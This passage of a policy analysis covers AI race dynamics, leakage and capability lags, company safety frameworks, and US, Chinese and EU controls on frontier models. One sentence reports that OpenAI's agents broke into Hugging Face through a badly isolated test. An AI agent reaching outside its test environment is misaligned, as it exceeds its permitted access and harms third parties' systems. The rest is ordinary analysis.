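The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Restrictions on the very best models are therefore unlikely to hold down the number of attacks, because attackers don't need those models to exploit old weaknesses. For the same reason, the rise in attacks is limited evidence about the capability lag. The NCSC did not publish how many attackers used open models and how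 many used resold accounts, and an American host can shut down only the resold accounts.

Price helps explain the appeal of open models. In UK AISI's tests, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

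### The delay a restriction really buys

Written as a formula, the time that a restriction gains is

effective delay = min(planned delay, capability lag).

In the earlier example of a head start, defenders repaired 10% of the remaining exposed systems each week, and a full 12-week delay left about 28% exposed. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after four weeks, the effective delay is four weeks, and about 66% (0.9⁴) of the systems are still exposed. Defenders have repaired 34% of the systems instead of 72%. The delay is two thirds shorter, but its benefit falls by slightly more than half, because defenders repair the most systems in the early weeks.

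Lags of four to eight months are much longer than 12 weeks, so a delay that short would usually run its full course. The measured lags are a bigger problem for long restrictions. Suppose a developer plans a one-year delay, but a rival releases a similar model after five months, or about 22 weeks. If 10% of the remaining exposed systems are repaired each week, about 10% are still exposed when the rival releases, compared with less than 1% after the full year. At the slower rate implied by Moody's data on real repairs, about 5.4% a week, 29% are still exposed instead of 6%. In either case, planning for a year gives no more protection than planning for five months, unless the longer restriction itself slows the rival.

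Relying on an average lag is risky even for a short delay. If a rival is equally likely to arrive after four weeks or after 30, the average is 17 weeks, about the same as Epoch's four months. A 12-week delay would then last only four weeks half the time, though a planner looking at the average might conclude it was safe. The expected share still exposed is 47%, rather than the 28% if the delay lasted all 12 weeks. A late arrival can't make up for the damage from an early one, because the restriction ends after 12 weeks anyway.

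The formula treats the rival's arrival as a single moment, but attackers gain ability gradually. Kimi K3 completed one in ten simulated attacks in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on harder networks a few months later. A rival model also ends the delay only for people who can use it to attack. GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI hosted it and kept safeguards on it, so its release didn't give everyone the same ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave that ability to anyone with enough hardware.

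Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 therefore delayed the spread of the ability to attack small corporate networks like those in the British tests by about five months, and keeping the limits in place longer won't extend that delay. The limits may still be delaying someone who wants to write new exploits for a well-protected browser. Kimi K3 could not finish one in July, and simulated network attacks don't show whether its successor can.

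## When do other countries undo one country's restriction?

Foreign developers can undo a restriction by supplying the capability it withholds, and foreign governments can do so by attracting the companies it drives away. This matters more for risks where the least careful country determines how safe everyone is than for risks where one country's good work protects people everywhere.

### Whose effort counts

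In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways that separate efforts can combine into something a whole community shares. The efforts can add up, as when households each save water during a drought. The weakest effort can decide the result, as with a sea wall that lets water in at its lowest point. Or the best effort can decide it, as when one laboratory develops a vaccine that everybody can use.

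Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is the amount that everyone gets. The other cases replace the minimum with the sum or the maximum. Suppose that country A puts 9 units of effort into safety and country B puts in 3:

| How efforts combine | Safety now | If A goes from 9 to 10 | If B goes from 3 to 4 |
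|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Weakest link | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In the weakest-link case, A gains nothing from its own extra effort and would do better to help B.

Published weights come close to this case. If five developers can build a model that breaks into company networks, and four keep theirs on their own servers while the fifth publishes its weights, anyone with the hardware can run one. Countries that can't build such a model don't matter here, so only a few developers have to hold back, but all of them must. If each of the five has an independent 90% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one of them were certain to hold back, that chance would rise only to 66%.

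Hirshleifer's weakest-link case doesn't fit exactly, because the published model may be somewhat weaker and the other four developers' caution still delays attackers until it appears. Cornes (2007) calls such in-between cases "weaker link", with Hirshleifer's as the extreme.

Shared safety research is close to the best-shot case. Once one laboratory publishes a better way to test or train models, the others can use it without repeating the research, though they still have to adopt it. Defence against ordinary cybercrime is closer to a sum of all countries' efforts, since each patched system or closed criminal account reduces harm a little, whichever country is responsible.

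In theory, free riding should be worst in the best-shot case, where everyone can wait for someone else to do the work, and mildest in the weakest-link case, where anyone who does too little worsens the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this in experiments. The finding is less reassuring for published weights, because a developer that publishes a model to win users and prestige benefits from being the weakest link, beyond the effort it saves.

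### Leakage

Suppose a restriction cuts the risk at home by R, and leakage L is the share of that cut which extra risky activity abroad cancels. The net cut is

R(1 − L).

Suppose R is 100 serious attacks a year. If L = 0.4, people who lost access at home carry out 40 additional attacks with foreign models, so the restriction prevents 60 attacks a year overall. If L = 1.3, they carry out 130 additional attacks, 30 more than the restriction prevents at home.

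Leakage (L) can exceed 1 even if many attackers give up. It is roughly the share of harmful activity that moves abroad, multiplied by how harmful it is after the move compared with before. If 60% moves to a foreign model that is only two thirds as useful to attackers, L is 0.4. If 65% moves to a model that refuses nothing and nobody monitors, and attackers do twice as much damage with it, L is 1.3. A restriction is therefore most likely to backfire when it drives people from a well-guarded hosted model to a capable open-weight one.

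Leakage also changes over time. It may be close to 0 before a foreign equivalent exists and close to 1 afterwards. In the earlier example of a one-year restriction that a rival overtakes after five months, leakage averages 7/12, or 58%, which is the same loss as an effective delay of five months instead of twelve.

Leakage was probably high for the technique that prompted the June 2026 order against Fable 5, because Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but it was probably low for anything that only Mythos 5 could do at the time.

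L can be negative. If foreign developers were distilling the restricted model, cutting them off slows them too, and the world gains more than R. We can't tell from usage figures which of these has happened, because a jump in the use of Chinese models after an American restriction could come mostly from harmless customers looking for a replacement.

### The two-country game

The leakage formula treats foreign activity as a reaction by users. Governments react too, and each may base its decision on what it expects the other to do. Let countries A and B each choose whether to restrict a dangerous line of AI development or to race ahead with it. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first:

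| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A restricts, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B restricts | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by racing whatever country B does. If B restricts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restricting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restricting. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would have gotten 3 by restricting. A promise to restrict does little here unless a country that breaks it faces a penalty.

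In the assurance game, which is also known as a stag hunt, A wants to restrict if B restricts and to race if B races. Both countries restricting is stable, and so is both racing. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, restricting is the better choice when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means p above 1/2. If being the only one to restrict is a disaster for A, worth −3 instead of 1, A needs p above 5/6. Two governments that both want restraint can then end up racing because each is only 80% sure of the other.

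Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Under this assumption, a country that slows down for safety always loses ground. But this measure of security leaves out disasters that would hit both countries, so the conclusion largely follows from the assumption.

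Adding such a disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the numbers in the dilemma are real amounts, and any racing brings a chance d of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − d), while mutual restraint is still worth 3. Once d passes 25%, a country that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers to restrict as well. Much of the dispute about whether restraint is possible therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

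When the risk is very low, countries may have no reason to agree on safety. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts as what game theorists call a deadlock, in which both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the risk that an unsafe player loses everything it has built up. Both players do better by being safe together only when p exceeds about 13%.

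*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that people who favour racing underrate its dangers, may overrate the benefits of winning, and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

Official statements are poor evidence of which game two countries are in, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rival to hold back and so will praise mutual restraint. A government's behavior when it believes its rival is holding back is better evidence. Matching the restraint would point to an assurance game, and using the opening to pull ahead would point to a prisoner's dilemma. Willingness to accept inspection also suggests an assurance game, because a country that plans to cheat has the most to lose from being inspected. So does a restriction that sets back a country's own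 developers and that no other country asked for.

The evidence about China is mixed. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development ahead of the superintelligence that Silicon Valley is chasing. If that is right, Beijing gains less from being first than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. But Moonshot could undo an American restriction just by publishing a good enough model, even if it isn't racing for superintelligence.

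### What models of AI races add

Two-by-two games leave out how many competitors there are and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds both. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

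A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

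| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams matters a great deal, particularly when there are only two. Adding teams usually makes things worse, but it can help when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

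In this model, teams are more dangerous when they know about each other's progress. A leader that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while teams without this information have less to react to. This doesn't show that AI developers should keep secrets, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards.

In newer models, rivals can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep improving a technology until they decide to stop, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once its rival has stopped, a firm compares the percentage that further progress would add to its profits with the risk of disaster from that progress. If progress adds 5% a month to profits and the monthly risk is 2%, the firm continues. If the risk is 6%, it stops too. Each firm can see the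 other stop, so a firm that stops when the risk is that high can count on its rival to follow.

Seeing a rival's decisions helps in this model, even though seeing its capability does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a government can safely find out whether a foreign laboratory has paused, even if learning that the laboratory's capability is close to their own would tempt domestic developers to hurry.

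Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. If trust is moderate, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. If trust is high, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Detecting a stop faster doesn't always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

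Fudenberg and Koh's second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and two firms' profits would each grow by 10% a year if both raced and 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried an effective disaster risk above 5% a year. But each might still gain by running ahead while the other kept pace, so a risk above 5% doesn't by itself make restraint stable. The paper finds that firms can sustain only racing when the risk is low, only keeping pace when it is high, and either one in between. Hidden progress inside companies makes keeping pace harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build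 a larger lead before anyone notices.

Models differ on whether large risks lead to restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* predicts restraint once the danger is great enough, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the players race however large the disaster would be. This could happen because a player who is sure that a rival will go ahead suffers the disaster either way, so only the prize for being first affects the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends mainly on whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does. The models assume an answer to that question, so they can't provide evidence for it.

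### Arbitrage and the Brussels effect

Companies can also undo a restriction by moving. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala, compares regulatory arbitrage to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's harbour tax. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work to a country without them, which then gives it a competitive advantage.

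Marwala names no AI developer that has done this, and moving is harder than the comparison suggests. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres, scarce chips and staff who may not want to emigrate. Launching a product in one country but not another, or selling it through a foreign subsidiary, is much easier.

A restriction can also spread beyond the market that imposes it. If that market is too large to abandon and separate versions of a product are expensive, a company may follow the strictest rules everywhere. This is called the Brussels effect, after the seat of the main EU institutions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

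They doubt that AI rules will spread this way soon. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe instead of adapting them for everyone, and governments treat AI as a matter of security and sovereignty. The three expect countries to set their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and to cooperate selectively on others. They also described President Trump's January 2025 executive order as an invitation for companies to move to the United States, but that description is less convincing now because the US government suspended two American models the following year.

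A restriction's effect abroad also depends on the type of rule, which the USB-C example doesn't show. A company usually tests a model once, before releasing it, so a large market that demands thorough tests may make the model safer for customers everywhere, in which case leakage is negative. A rule about who may use the model is easier to confine to one country. The order against Fable 5 spread worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and companies that build nationality checks will be able to limit the next such order to the users it covers.

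A developer that gives its model weights away has fewer sales to lose by ignoring a foreign market's rules. But Moonshot also sells hosted access, so a large market would still have some influence over it.

Governments can reduce arbitrage by aligning their rules or by closing their markets to products from laxer countries. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that they will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the cost of splitting the world market, which may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs.

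### "China will not"

American opponents of AI rules often argue that restraint is pointless because China won't join in. In August 2026, David Sacks wrote that a federal AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology executives and investors have made this case in advertisements and policy papers. One of them, Marc Andreessen, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These executives and investors have a financial interest in light regulation, but their argument could still be right.

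The argument is strongest for weakest-link risks. If the US government permanently barred American companies from releasing models with a certain hacking ability, attackers would still get that ability once a Chinese developer published an equivalent model. For Mythos 5, that took about five months.

Sacks's argument is much weaker for dangers that arise inside American companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because a test was badly isolated. A rule requiring proper isolation would have made such a break-in less likely whatever China did, and it would not have driven attackers to a foreign model. Rules that protect model weights from theft may even extend the American lead. The argument therefore applies to only some restrictions and doesn't justify a blanket objection to regulation.

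How much of its lead the United States loses also depends on the rule. If every new model had to wait 30 days for a government test, the delay would take up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of four to eight months, which isn't trivial. But the delays wouldn't add up across models, because the company could work on the next model while it waited, so each release would come only a month later than it otherwise would have. A rule that took researchers or computing power away from development would reduce the lead more. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) concludes that the overall effect of safety rules on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain.

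In an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, Helen Toner called fears that regulation would mean losing to China overblown. According to a summary by CSET, her research centre at Georgetown University, her reasons were that Chinese developers lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. Her argument is less reassuring now that the lag is a matter of months.

Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget and policy director of the Senate intelligence committee, argue in The Cipher Brief that Washington is "fighting the last war." They write that it could win on benchmarks and chips but lose the contest that matters, spreading AI safely through the world economy. They want the United States to build international standards with like-minded partners, check compliance, and agree on guardrails for open-source AI in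 civil use.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real. He disputes the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible and deny China as much as possible.

The short capability lags support Graylin and Rosenwasser so far, because no lead in AI has lasted long enough to look permanent. The best reply is that a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei believes this process has begun. But the same process would also make a race more dangerous, so it strengthens the case for restraint as well as the case for speed.

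Believing that China will never hold back can also help make it true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every major power says it supports responsible AI but puts off real limits because of the race. Chinese officials can point to American deregulation just as Sacks points to China. In an assurance game, that mutual suspicion is enough to keep both sides racing.

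### Amodei's change of position

Amodei takes the competition with China as seriously as Sacks does but draws a different conclusion. Until 2026 he mainly favoured transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules. Outside testers would have to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed these tests.

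He did not make these rules depend on China adopting them. To deal with an unrestrained rival, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

This plan uses one restriction to make another practical. If chip controls keep China well behind, American developers have time to run tests. But China's best open-weight models are only months behind, so the plan depends on the controls working better than they have. The plan also makes trust harder to build, because Beijing has less reason to believe an offer of mutual restraint from a coalition that is trying to hold it back.

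Amodei is more cautious about slowing development itself. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. By December, he was willing to support a pause, but only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

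These positions are fairly consistent. Amodei supports acting alone when a measure makes a company's own models safer, but insists that others join when acting alone would mainly hand them the lead. This is roughly consistent with the leakage formula, though it also benefits Anthropic, which stays at the front in the meantime. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's earlier suggestion of a coordinated slowdown as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Whether or not they are right, an offer of restraint does little to build trust if the other side sees it as marketing.

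### The same problem among companies

Executives at competing companies describe their situation as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

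Companies have written the same condition into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which protections a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at that time contained a similar exception. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

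Companies revise these documents often. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Weakest-link reasoning explains why a company would want such a clause. If a careless rival has already made a dangerous ability available, a more careful company adds little protection by holding back. But the company itself decides when the condition applies, and it saves money by deciding that it does. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its protections can fall, but only relative to the rival's. If the least careful developer's protection falls from 8 to 2 on some scale, a company that has been at 9 could drop to 3 and still keep that promise.

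Companies could also use conditional promises to increase safety, by agreeing to tighten their rules if others do. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for pacing AI development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Such promises work only if each company knows what the others are building before they release it. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's, could help with this. Agreeing to limit speed also raises a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

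The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Self-policing can improve a company's practices, but it gives competitors little reason to believe those practices have improved.

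Amodei also relies on competitive pressure, which needs no agreement and which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. The evidence is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible where companies compete for the same people and customers, so it should work better between Anthropic and OpenAI than between Anthropic and Moonshot.

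## How do US, Chinese and EU restrictions differ?

The United States, China and the European Union control different steps between building a model and using it. US federal testing before release is voluntary, but the government has cut off individual models by order. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the Chinese public, and in October 2026 it proposed export licences for its largest models. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit who may use the models or where their weights may be sent.

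| Question | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be tested before release? | Nobody under federal law; voluntary review of up to 30 days | Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Developers must test the most powerful models, but need no approval |
| Who may use a hosted model? | Anyone, unless the government orders otherwise | Foreigners may, even under the draft export rules | Anyone |
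| May weights leave? | Yes, unless the government orders otherwise | Draft: the largest models need a licence, and those trained on "core data" may not leave | Yes |
| May a developer publish weights? | Yes | Yes, with registration now and an automatic licence under the draft | Yes, but the most powerful models keep their safety duties |
| Do the rules reach use inside the laboratory? | Only through state law | The rules for public services don't | Mostly not |

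The Chinese entries on exports follow the October draft, except for the registration duty, which already applies.

### The US licence for weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies got exceptions, China and embargoed countries faced the strictest limits, and "middle countries" had to meet conditions. Companies had 120 days to comply.

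The rule didn't cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. This was sensible, because requiring a licence for a closed model protects little once anyone can download a better one.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. As a result, nobody knows how well a general licence for weights would have worked.

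The Diffusion rule would not have stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic kept the weights on machines it controlled. The June 2026 directive went further. According to Mayer Brown, if the directive controls the AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, it is the first to do so.

The US government also wants foreigners to buy American AI. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of US companies to propose packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The paper describes a "dual-track approach" in which the government reviews chip exports more tightly while promoting American systems and security standards abroad. These aims can conflict, because a foreign customer has less reason to build on an American model if the US government might cut off access.

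### Voluntary review and state laws

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of federal screening before release. It rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can legally refuse screening, though the directive against Anthropic ten days later made refusing much riskier. The main federal addition since then has been the September accord, also voluntary, in which six companies promised internal controls and audits.

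The order's threshold for review is classified, so a foreign government that wanted to match the American standard wouldn't know what to match. One argument for secrecy is that a detailed public test could show attackers which abilities worry the government most.

State laws are public and binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which is planned to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

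Neither state tests models or approves releases. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so companies can't be sure how long these duties will last.

### China's assessment for public services

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this works much like an approval process, because regulators examine the models and can delay a launch.

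The assessment mostly concerns what a model writes. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A model could pass these tests and still be able to break into a company network. British and American government testers, by contrast, concentrate on abilities such as hacking.

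The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore sell a model only to foreigners without going through the assessment.

Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance development and security. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), he warns against reading China's support for open models as a decision to ignore their risks. He notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for more open source and, in the same speech, for security and "controllability". The 2023 rules also commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

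### Announcement No. 48

Two months later, on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a partial answer in Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), CSET's translation of the previous version, explains the list's two parts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a review.

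A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out from the draft's annex:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of its training data. Exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law, would be prohibited, while exports of those trained on "important data", the next category down, would be restricted.

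The draft would also restrict technology that coordinates AI agents. Under one of several alternative tests, the technology would have to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, and the agents would have to meet targets for speed and consistency. The draft would prohibit agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work if they performed well enough. Other entries would restrict the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

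Two entries deal directly with hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said that hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, but did not explain how the ministry would treat a general-purpose model that can write malware. Depending on how the ministry interprets the prohibition, it could cover only specialised tools or almost any frontier model.

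### What would count as an export

The spokesperson's answers, in *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (CCTV News, 2026), give the clearest account of how the controls would work. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model in the restricted category, that gives these results:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
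|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through a website, app or API | Not controlled |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not controlled |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Controlled, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |

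Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt. The ministry expects automatic licences to let companies export almost as soon as they file.

The controls would therefore affect few existing models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. But the open versions of both are already public and so exempt, according to *No Escape Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. Rong adds that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the global top ten, but its full weights are public too. Of the models Rong discusses, only Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters, would lack this exemption.

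Companies must already register before they export any technology in the draft. This applies when they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The ministry learns from registration who is sending what to whom, for what purpose and at what price, but registration isn't a licence. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, had reported the day before that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed registration. That was six days after the duty began, so registration doesn't seem to have delayed them much.

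*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration didn't open foreign markets to the company either.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The registration duty applies until a final version takes effect, and the announcement sets no date for that.

### Why Beijing wants these controls

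The ministry says its main reason for the revision is security, and that the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country. Rong sees a shift towards prioritizing "technological sovereignty" and thinks the Manus case was an important cause. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. Under the new announcement, a company would have to register such a change of control before completing it.

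The draft fits Rong's explanation better than it fits a policy aimed mainly at misuse. It makes publishing a model's weights easier than installing a closed model for one foreign customer, even though the developer could identify that customer and hold it to a contract. A government worried mostly about hackers would be strictest about published weights, because it can't recall them. The draft's rules make sense if the government wants to keep ownership and know-how in China while Chinese models spread abroad.

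Industry may have influenced the result. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the draft had changed over several months and reflected many of the companies' concerns. Companies now mostly want clearer instructions for applying it.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that China's approach is fairer than the American one because it classifies technologies rather than countries. China's approach does differ from the Diffusion rule in this way, but the ministry also promises extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting. That also gives some countries an advantage, though a much smaller one than the Diffusion rule gave American allies.

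The commentary's argument about testing is stronger. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, while testing one takes far fewer, which means many more governments and researchers can test a model than can build one. The British tests of Kimi support this, though testing a published model can't undo its release.

Beijing could also tighten the system later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The draft doesn't limit that access. But once companies need an automatic licence for each new open release, the ministry could start reviewing those releases properly without building a new system.

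### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

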